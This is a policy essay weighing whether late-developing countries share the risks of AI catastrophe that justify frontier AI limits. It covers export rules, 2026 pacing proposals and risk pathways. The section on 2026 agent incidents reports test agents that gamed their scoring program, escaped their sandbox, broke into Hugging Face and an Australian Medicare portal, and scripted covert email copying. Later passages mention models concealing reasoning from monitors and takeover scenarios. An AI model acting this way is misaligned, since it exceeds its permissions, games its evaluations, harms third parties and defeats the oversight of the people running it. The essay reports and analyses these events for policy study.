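# Shared exposure to AI catastrophe as a reply to the ladder-pulling objection

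## What do the ladder-pulling objection and the shared-exposure reply say?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and people elsewhere use what those companies release. Frontier limits are rules that cap, pause, license or deny the training or release of these models, or the specialised chips needed to train them. The main argument for such limits is that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, a model might help someone engineer a pandemic, or there might be a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

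Most late-developing countries, meaning low- and middle-income countries still catching up economically, build no frontier AI. Their governments can raise the ladder-pulling objection, that limits on frontier AI stop latecomers from using the means by which the leading countries rose. The shared-exposure reply is that late-developing countries have their own reasons to want these limits, because an AI catastrophe would affect them too. Both claims could be true, since a rule can protect a country and also hold it back.

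### List, Chang and the AI version

The ladder image comes from the German economist Friedrich List's *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). List argued that Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and shipping restrictions, then began to recommend free trade once no rival could match it. He wrote that whoever reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up", leaving others no way to follow. He recommended temporary protection for young industries in places such as the German states, but not in the tropics, which he thought should go on exporting raw materials.

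Ha-Joon Chang, a development economist at Cambridge, revived the image in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), which compares the policies that rich countries recommend to poor ones with those they followed when they were poorer themselves. The United States kept some of the world's highest tariffs on manufactured goods for most of the century before the Second World War, and the Netherlands had no patent law from 1869 to 1912. Rich governments, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund later pressed poor countries to cut tariffs and adopt strong patent laws. Such rules formally treat every country alike, but their effect on a country depends on how developed it was when they took effect.

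The objection applies to AI in the same way. Leading companies trained each generation of models with more compute (here, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) and faced few legal limits. Suppose three companies had trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations before governments agreed to ban training runs above that number. Those companies would keep their models and the customers, income and experience that came with them. A company in Brazil or Kenya that reached the limit ten years later would have to stop there. A limit on measured capability, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws, would work the same way.

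The analogy with nineteenth-century tariffs is imperfect. A state could raise a tariff on its own, but a country that wants to train large models today depends heavily on chips that American firms design, so the leaders can withhold the means of catching up. A tariff on cloth also put no third country in physical danger, whereas the shared-exposure reply claims that frontier AI does.

Most late-developing countries would probably climb the ladder more by using AI than by building it. According to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), high public debt leaves their governments little money for costly AI industrial policy, and the more attainable opportunity is adoption by businesses. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) described a hope of skipping whole stages of development, as many countries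 did when they adopted mobile phones without building out landlines. A cap on very large training runs would not affect most of these uses unless it delayed the models these countries want to adopt.

### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The United States has once adopted the kind of restriction the objection complains about. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train large models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan and Norway, could buy GPUs almost freely. Exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of refusal. The middle tier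 held all other countries, including India, Indonesia, Switzerland and Yemen. All eighteen allies are high-income economies, so every late-developing country was in one of the two lower tiers.

Each middle-tier country could import chips equal in power to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI work. This allowance, worth about $1.25 billion, had to last through 2027. It exceeded the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But the rule fixed the allowance in terms of processing power, so the limit grew tighter as chips improved. By CSIS's conversion, it covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip or 13,200 of the one after, and would have covered about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation.

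Companies in the middle tier could apply for a special status that raised their ceiling in stages, to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The rule, as quoted in The Diplomat, set these quotas "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what American officials expected a frontier training run to need. Companies with the status could not use their chips for frontier models, and American cloud providers could not rent them capacity for that purpose. The licensing policy allowed the middle tier to "develop any AI models short of the frontier".

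One defence of the rule was that hardly any of these countries would have reached the frontier anyway. CSIS answered that "you were never going to win anyway" is a very different message from "you are not allowed to try", and predicted resentment. However, the rule would have made access easier for some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia who had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. Malaysia stood to lose most, since developers there planned about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, much of it for foreign tenants.

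It is doubtful how far the framework served safety. CSIS interpreted the limits on the middle tier as largely a way to reduce the surplus chips that China could obtain. The usual public rationale was preventing misuse by bad actors, but The Diplomat objected that people can already misuse today's models whether or not most of the world is a generation behind. This is a fair objection to the tiers, but the worry about misuse remains, because stronger models could bring dangers that present ones lack.

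The caps never applied to any country. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The United States kept its chip controls on China.

### The pacing calls of September 2026

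The current dispute started on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that each frontier company admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

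The essay also called for any global decision on pace to be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies", in a passage quoted by The Irish Times. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, act against smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), which took the quotation from China's state-run Global Times. The proposal therefore combined a slower pace for the leaders with denying chips to their nearest follower, and the ladder-pulling objection applies far more strongly to the second part.

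Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urged all parties to work together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). In the reported remarks, Guo objected to the treatment of China but did not address slowing down. State media made the ladder-pulling charge directly. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an attempt to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A senior Chinese security official had written in an essay the day before that "certain nations" use their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's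 AI development* (2026).

China builds frontier AI itself, so it can speak for late-developing countries only in part. The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as China, met in New Delhi that same weekend. In their declaration, they wrote of AI's "immense opportunity" and of wider access, and mentioned risks more briefly. The Irish Times noted that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, nonetheless backed outside checks on AI companies. In India, Kumari (2026) asked in *AI slow down* whether other countries would have any say if Washington and Beijing set the pace between them.

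Some Americans also suspect that the call for a slowdown is self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. President Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Since October both governments have continued to talk and compete. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had described a new dialogue with China in which the two sides expect to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. Beijing had welcomed the channel in September while insisting, in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*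 (2026), that the United Nations should be the main forum. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the call into principles for American legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and again asked Washington not to loosen export controls.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), published in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reported that the Commerce Department issued a chip rule the same day. The rule targets companies headquartered in China or other countries of concern that reach advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Unlike the 2025 caps, it does not restrict the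 third countries themselves, though places that rent capacity to Chinese firms will probably lose business. The signatories include India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the middle tier in 2025. India is the only low- or middle-income country among the ten. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

### Four kinds of limit

The strength of the ladder-pulling objection depends on whether the policy is a pause by the leaders, a universal cap, a licensing system or the denial of chips to some countries. People on both sides nonetheless argue about "slowing AI" as though it were a single policy.

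A pause by the leaders is the hardest measure to describe as ladder-pulling, because the leaders stop while everyone behind them may continue. Followers could still be worse off, because they learn from the leaders' releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American releases. If American companies delayed releasing finished models by six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months' fewer fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or grow. Limits on the compute or methods that American companies use would shrink their lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates for one follower with strong laboratories. A country that only imports AI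 would mainly wait longer for new products.

A universal cap sets the same limit for everyone, and its effect depends mostly on where that limit is. If governments set it below what the leaders have already built and make them withdraw their stronger models, the leaders give up the most. If the leaders may keep those models, the cap freezes the ranking in the way that List described. Efficient latecomers might also advance further under a compute cap than its drafters intended. By The Diplomat's account, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model comparable to the leading ones on little more than 2,000 restricted chips.

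Licensing lets anyone proceed who meets the conditions, but incumbents can meet them more cheaply, and the issuer decides who has met them. Under the Diffusion Framework, for example, a middle-tier company seeking special status needed approval from four US federal departments, and officials "strongly encouraged" its government to reach an agreement with Washington beforehand. CSIS judged that large American cloud companies already did much of the required security and reporting work as routine. A licence from an international body with seats for late-developing countries would answer part of this complaint, though a poor country's companies would still face the cost of compliance.

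The objection is strongest against denying chips to particular countries, because the leaders in AI carry on while those countries lose the means to follow. Defenders of denial can say that a dangerous government should not have dangerous tools, but that argument does not obviously cover Malaysia or India.

### The reply as an argument

Stated in full, the shared-exposure reply has three premises.

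1. Some AI catastrophes would reach every country, including countries that build no frontier AI.
2. For a late-developing country, the harm that frontier limits avoid outweighs what the limits cost it.
3. The limits, with that country's participation, do reduce the harm.

If all three hold, a late-developing country has reasons of its own to want frontier limits, whoever first proposed them.

A little notation makes the commitments plainer. Let D be the damage that a catastrophe would do in one country, p its probability without limits, q its probability when every country keeps the limits, and C what the limits cost the country in question. Premise 1 amounts to D being greater than zero everywhere, and premise 3 to q being smaller than p. Premise 2 is then the claim that

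(p − q) × D > C.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that limits cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point and that the catastrophe would cost the country ten years' income. The limits are then worth a tenth of a year's income to the country, and it should want them if they cost less than that. Somebody who thinks the cut in probability is a hundred times smaller can use the same formula and conclude that the limits aren't worth their cost. Disagreements about premise 2 are therefore often disagreements about p and q, which nobody has measured.

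The words "with that country's participation" in premise 3 raise a further difficulty. Let r be the probability when everyone else keeps the limits and this one country does not. Joining is then worth (r − q) × D to the country, which may be far less than (p − q) × D. For a country with no frontier developers and few large data centres, r and q may be nearly equal. Such a country has good reason to hope that others accept limits but very little reason to accept them itself. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from something without contributing to it. Malaysia's participation matters more, because developers could rent data centres there to evade limits elsewhere.

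If sound, the reply would refute the claim that frontier limits serve only the incumbents, without assuming anything about the incumbents' motives. Amodei wants to preserve an American lead and his company would profit from it, but his warning about uncontrolled agents could still be correct, and a botnet that spread across the internet would also reach countries without AI companies. Karpf was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that the concern is genuine. Even if it were not, a late-developing country would need to ask whether the danger is real and whether the limits reduce it.

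The shared-exposure reply does little to defend chip denial. It relies on a country's own reasons for taking part, and a country that is denied chips isn't being asked to take part in anything. To use the reply, defenders of denial would have to show that keeping chips out of Indonesia, for example, makes Indonesians safer. But the case for the Diffusion Framework, as CSIS reconstructed it, was mainly about China.

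The reply also does not settle whether the burdens are fairly shared. A universal cap might protect Kenya and the United States equally, but let American companies keep their trained models and the income from them while Kenyan companies gave up the chance to build their own. Kenya could have enough reason to sign such an agreement and still have a legitimate complaint about its terms.

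## Which AI catastrophes would reach countries that build no frontier AI?

The shared-exposure reply starts from the premise that some AI catastrophes would reach every country, including those with no frontier developer. Writers on AI risk often discuss an engineered pandemic, loss of control over AI, attacks on shared digital infrastructure, war between the leading AI powers, and a lasting concentration of power. A country could be fully exposed to one of these and almost safe from another.

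In the earlier notation, frontier limits cut the probability of catastrophe by p − q, and D is the damage to a given country. If a catastrophe elsewhere is certain to reach that country, the limits are worth (p − q) × D to it. If the chance of its reaching the country is t, they are worth (p − q) × t × D. For a new and very contagious virus, t might be close to 1. If ordinary precautions would stop nine in ten cyberattacks on a country's networks, t for such attacks is 0.1, and the limits are worth a tenth as much as they would be if every attack got through. That country could also reduce its risk without frontier limits by spending money on better precautions.

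### An engineered pandemic

A frontier model built abroad could lead to a pandemic in, say, Ghana in a few steps. Someone in any country gets help from the model that they could not have got elsewhere, makes a dangerous pathogen and releases it, and travellers carry it abroad. Borders rarely stop such a virus for long. During COVID-19, New Zealand eliminated local spread in 2020 and several Pacific island states kept the virus out for about two years, but nearly every country had reported cases by the end of 2022. The countries that held it off were mostly islands that could halt travel and wait for vaccines. A landlocked country that depends on trade cannot do that, so t is probably close to 1 for most countries.

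It is much less certain that AI would give the attacker useful help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

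Too few participants succeeded in either group for the trial to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants succeeded with AI than without it, and the AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). Both groups nonetheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

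Sceptics can fairly cite this trial as evidence that skill on paper does not carry over to the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet models that did this well on written tests gave Hong's novices little help. However, according to a Homeland Security Newswire summary, researchers at SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, more accurate models could help them more. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for models from late 2026.

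Developers have mostly judged chemical and biological risks by what they cannot rule out. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI treated two products as having "High capability" in this field although it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards for similar reasons, and a Google DeepMind model set off one of the company's early-warning alerts for these risks. These were precautions, and a company may have a legal or commercial interest in being seen to take them.

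In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, put the number of cases at five. The quoted wording describes what the work could have supported, not what the scientists intended. Still, the cases show a limit of the novice trial, since a model might do little for a beginner and still save a trained scientist months.

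There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Scientists did use AI models to design entirely new viruses in 2026, but those infect bacteria, not people, according to *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) by RAND, an American research organisation. Anyone trying to turn a model's answer into an outbreak still faces obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment and passing the screening of orders. RAND doubts that any single safeguard would be enough and recommends several layers, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Late-developing countries control few of those layers, because most of the models and many of the suppliers are abroad.

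### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It would require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and operate in an environment that gives them the opportunity. To hurt people in a country without a frontier developer, such a system would also have to either escape the developer's computers and keep itself running elsewhere, or gain influence over things that matter abroad, such as banks or armies.

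Each step offers a chance to stop the system. The developer might notice, and cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent computers. A government could disconnect its networks, though few could stay disconnected for long. None of this would matter if the system killed everybody. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes how that might happen. He is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his account, billions of AI agents could have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He thinks a swarm of them might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

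Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree sharply. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They judged that current systems could not cause such outcomes, since agents still failed on long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to rented computers. But they based this judgement on evidence published before December 2025, some of which is now out of date.

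In September 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions, returned to the question after the attack on Hugging Face. Its brief defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two documents are not fully independent.

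### The agent incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began in July during an OpenAI test of its agents' cybersecurity skills. The agents traded information through a message channel that nobody had approved. Investigators from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents also looked for ways to fool the scoring program, according to *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI run out of control and destroy humanity?"), an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The agents escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they remained from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the agents had also taken over much of OpenAI's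 computing infrastructure.

OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. They entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to reconstruct how the intrusion was handled. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that agents affected at least five Australian government sites and that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Australia has no frontier developer. No Australian had to want, buy or use the agents for them to arrive, which is what the first premise of the shared-exposure reply requires.

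None of this was a catastrophe. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had read patients' records, deleted anything or kept access to the Medicare portal. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a better score on a test, which gave them little use for a hospital's data or a government's collapse. People could also still stop them. In Christiano's view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but the agents lacked the ambition to take over and did not treat people as obstacles. In a third case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

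Commentators disagree about how much these events reveal about worse ones. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. The panel's account partly supports them. It accepted that the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and its brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, listed failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". But the panel also worried that current training leads agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, which basic cybersecurity would not fix. The dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the premise that countries without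 frontier AI are exposed. A careless American company and an uncontrollable AI system could do the same harm to an Australian health service. If Tucker and colleagues are right, though, governments abroad might get more protection from making such companies pay for damage than from capping the size of their models.

### Attacks on shared digital infrastructure

Countries with no AI industry use the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks as everyone else. An AI model could find a flaw in widely used software, and a criminal, a state or a stray AI agent could exploit it before anyone fixes it. In May 2017, before such models existed, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so machines with the update were mostly safe in every country. The attack largely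 stopped when a researcher in Britain found and triggered a switch hidden in the ransomware's code.

AI probably makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, according to Bengio and colleagues, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Up to the end of 2025, however, AI had mainly sped up known methods, and people still directed the attacks. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because both can use AI to find software flaws. To become a catastrophe that causes mass death, a cyberattack would have to disable power, water or hospitals for weeks in many places at once. No such attack is on record, and people have usually been able to restore services by hand.

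A country can do a good deal to protect itself by installing updates promptly, keeping backups, and not running every ministry on one supplier's software. Poorer countries often struggle to pay for these measures, but the measures don't depend on the United States or China accepting limits on frontier AI. Some of those limits could even make protection harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions risk slowing the spread of defensive tools. A government choosing between a cap on frontier models and early access to a model that repairs its software might reasonably choose the access.

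### War between AI powers

Frontier AI might make war between the United States and China more likely. One government might fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or disable its missiles, and strike before that happened. Automated systems might escalate a crisis before diplomats could talk to each other. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The case for these links rests mainly on argument and analogy with earlier arms races. Official reviews add little, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no chapter on war and the UN panel's mandate covers only non-military AI.

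A conventional war would reach a country like Bangladesh through lost trade, more expensive fuel and shortages of supplies, which would be very damaging but would not threaten its existence. A nuclear war could be much worse, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests even in countries that were not attacked. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Their result depends on how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a smaller nuclear war and found that far less soot would rise that high.

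A limit on frontier AI that both rivals accept and can verify might reduce the fear that leads to a first strike. Denying chips to one rival could increase that fear by persuading its government that it will only get weaker if it waits. So a late-developing country worried about war has a reason to want an agreement between the two powers, and may also have a reason to oppose chip denial.

### A lasting concentration of power

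Many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to UN India's *AI explained*. The UN panel warned, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, that such countries can end up using AI with little say over its rules, its safeguards or how well it suits local needs.

Most countries import their aircraft and operating systems without losing their independence. Dependence on AI would become a catastrophe if whoever controlled the models could use them to rule and could not be removed afterwards. A foreign company might run a country's tax collection, courts and police systems, and the company's home government could threaten to switch them off. A president with AI-run security forces might no longer need soldiers who could refuse an order. Bengio and colleagues also describe the risk that somebody could tamper with a model during its development to gain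 hidden influence over everyone who used it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that such tampering would work in practice on a large scale.

Before dependence on a supplier becomes permanent, a government can buy from rival suppliers, build capacity with its neighbours, or run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Because developers cannot recall these models, they protect a government against a supplier's threats, but they also create a biosecurity problem.

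The risk of concentrated power is also hard to use in the shared-exposure reply, because the ladder-pulling objection is itself a complaint about concentrated power. A cap that let the leaders keep their strongest models would prolong other countries' dependence on them. A late-developing country that fears domination has reason to support limits that bind the leaders, such as outside audits or rules on selling AI to security services, and to oppose limits that bind only those behind them.

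### Sorting the pathways

The same pathway can lead to different kinds of harm, so sorting outcomes by how far they would spread is more useful than sorting them by pathway.

| Reach of the harm | Outcomes | What one country could do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No country spared | Human extinction, most plausibly after loss of control | Almost nothing once it had begun |
| Uneven spread | Severe pandemic, nuclear war, lasting concentration of power | Close borders, stock food and vaccines, vary its suppliers |
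| Possible to contain | Most attacks on software, intrusions like those of 2026 | Update systems, keep backups, disconnect |

The shared-exposure reply is strongest against extinction, where t is 1 for every country and D is the loss of everything, in Kenya as much as in the United States. No amount of spending at home would help. A government that believed frontier limits cut the probability of extinction by a worthwhile amount would have reason to want them even if it distrusted everyone who proposed them. Bengio made a similar appeal on 23 September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, telling the Council that it faced a threat none of its members would choose.

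When a catastrophe would harm countries unevenly, the reply still has force but needs more argument. Pandemics and nuclear winters cross borders, and the countries that suffer most may be those that had least to do with the cause. But a country's exposure depends on its geography, food supply and hospitals, and it might save more lives by spending money on those hospitals than on enforcing a limit on AI. An engineered pandemic probably makes the best practical case of the three, since few countries could keep it out and its link to limits on models is fairly direct.

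The reply is weakest for harms that a country could contain. A low t makes frontier limits less valuable to the country, and defences at home help against all hackers, including those who use no AI. Containable events are still relevant to the rest, because the same loss of oversight that let test agents into a Medicare portal could, with more capable agents and worse aims, cause a harm that nobody could contain. The dispute over what the 2026 incidents mean therefore matters to both sides.

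### How likely is the worst case?

The shared-exposure reply is strongest for the catastrophes whose probability is hardest to estimate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, estimated risks up to 2100. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

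*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover, rather than extinction, at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes people will do better than that. Even allowing for these differences, the estimates run from well under 1% to about 50%. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had seen none of the systems now in dispute.

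Sceptics have good reasons to distrust the high figures. No one has observed an AI takeover, so there is no record to check forecasters against. Many of the people who give high estimates work for AI companies or have spent their careers on the danger. Many steps separate a cheating agent from the end of humanity, and Lianhe Zaobao's article pointed out that a system that carries out one intrusion is still far from being able to hold on to resources and keep people from intervening. Hong's novices also failed at tasks that the models could describe in detail.

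The sceptics' weakest point may be their confidence in monitoring. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing an Axios report, described signs that some unreleased models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. If these claims, which come from unnamed sources, are accurate, a developer might see nothing wrong until an agent had already acted.

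The most a late-developing country can expect to gain from frontier limits depends on which risk estimate it accepts, because the reduction in risk, p − q, cannot exceed p. A government that trusts the superforecasters can expect the limits to reduce extinction risk before 2100 by at most 0.38 percentage points, while one that trusts Christiano could expect a much larger reduction.

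## Would poorer countries suffer more than rich ones?

Estimates of extinction risk give one probability for the whole world, but the damage, D, can differ between countries. If a pandemic would kill 3% of people in Malawi and 1% in Norway, a given cut in its probability would save three times as many lives per head in Malawi, and the shared-exposure reply would be stronger there. If poorer countries would suffer less, because their people are younger or rely less on computers, the reply would be weaker for the governments it is meant to persuade.

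### Six vulnerabilities

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that advanced AI would disproportionately harm countries that are already vulnerable. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work, and they expect such systems within five to ten years. They exclude China and Singapore from the Global South.

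The paper describes six dangers. Machines could take over the work that poorer countries now sell, starting with the IT and telephone services that Western companies outsource to them, so that cheap labour would no longer be an advantage. Wars could become more destructive, since AI weapons make it politically easier to fight and foreign powers already supply drones to factions in countries such as Sudan. Dictators could watch people constantly and command security forces that never disobey out of conscience, often where courts and civil society are too weak to resist. Manipulation could work better where people trust AI more and have had less schooling. Models trained mostly on Western text could push local cultures aside. A system with harmful goals of its own could cause mass death or human extinction.

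Only the last of these is itself the kind of catastrophe that the shared-exposure reply relies on. The section on war also mentions AI-designed bioweapons, though, and a dictatorship that nobody could remove would be a lasting concentration of power. Job losses and cultural pressure are gradual and come mostly from people using AI, so a cap on training might do little about them.

Of the six arguments, only the one about mass death does not depend on a local weakness. Abungu and colleagues argue that deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust, because richer countries develop the technology and get most of the benefit. They don't claim that a misaligned system would kill a larger share of people in Kenya than in Canada. They give poorer countries several reasons to worry about AI, but no evidence that the worst catastrophe would hit them harder.

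They also doubt that a country could protect itself alone, and write that domestic efforts "may have limited usefulness". People can get around a national block on an online model with a virtual private network, as many do in China. A government that wanted to slow a model down would have to find the data centres running it, which might be abroad. They add that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. This was a little too strong, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. These points are about keeping AI out, and a country that can't reliably block a foreign model can still buy oxygen and train nurses. The paper proposes expert study groups, national policies and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments, but it does not call for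 caps.

### COVID-19 by income group

COVID-19 reached nearly every country, so it is a measured example of unequal damage from a shared danger. The most useful measure is excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal number, because many poorer countries tested too few people for their official COVID death counts to be a good guide. Wong, Brooks and colleagues (2023) report in *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* that low-income countries' detailed reports to the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 and 2021 contained 859 COVID deaths among people aged 60 and over. WHO's modellers estimated about 520,000 excess deaths in the same group.

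In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) projected a normal number of deaths for each country from the trend of earlier years, usually 2015 to 2019, and subtracted it from the number that occurred. Only 100 of WHO's 194 member states had monthly national figures. For most of the others, the team predicted deaths using reported COVID deaths, test results, temperature, lockdown rules, rates of diabetes and heart disease, and whether the country was high-income. They estimated India's total by scaling up records from 17 of its 36 states and territories. They estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide, with a 95% credible interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million.

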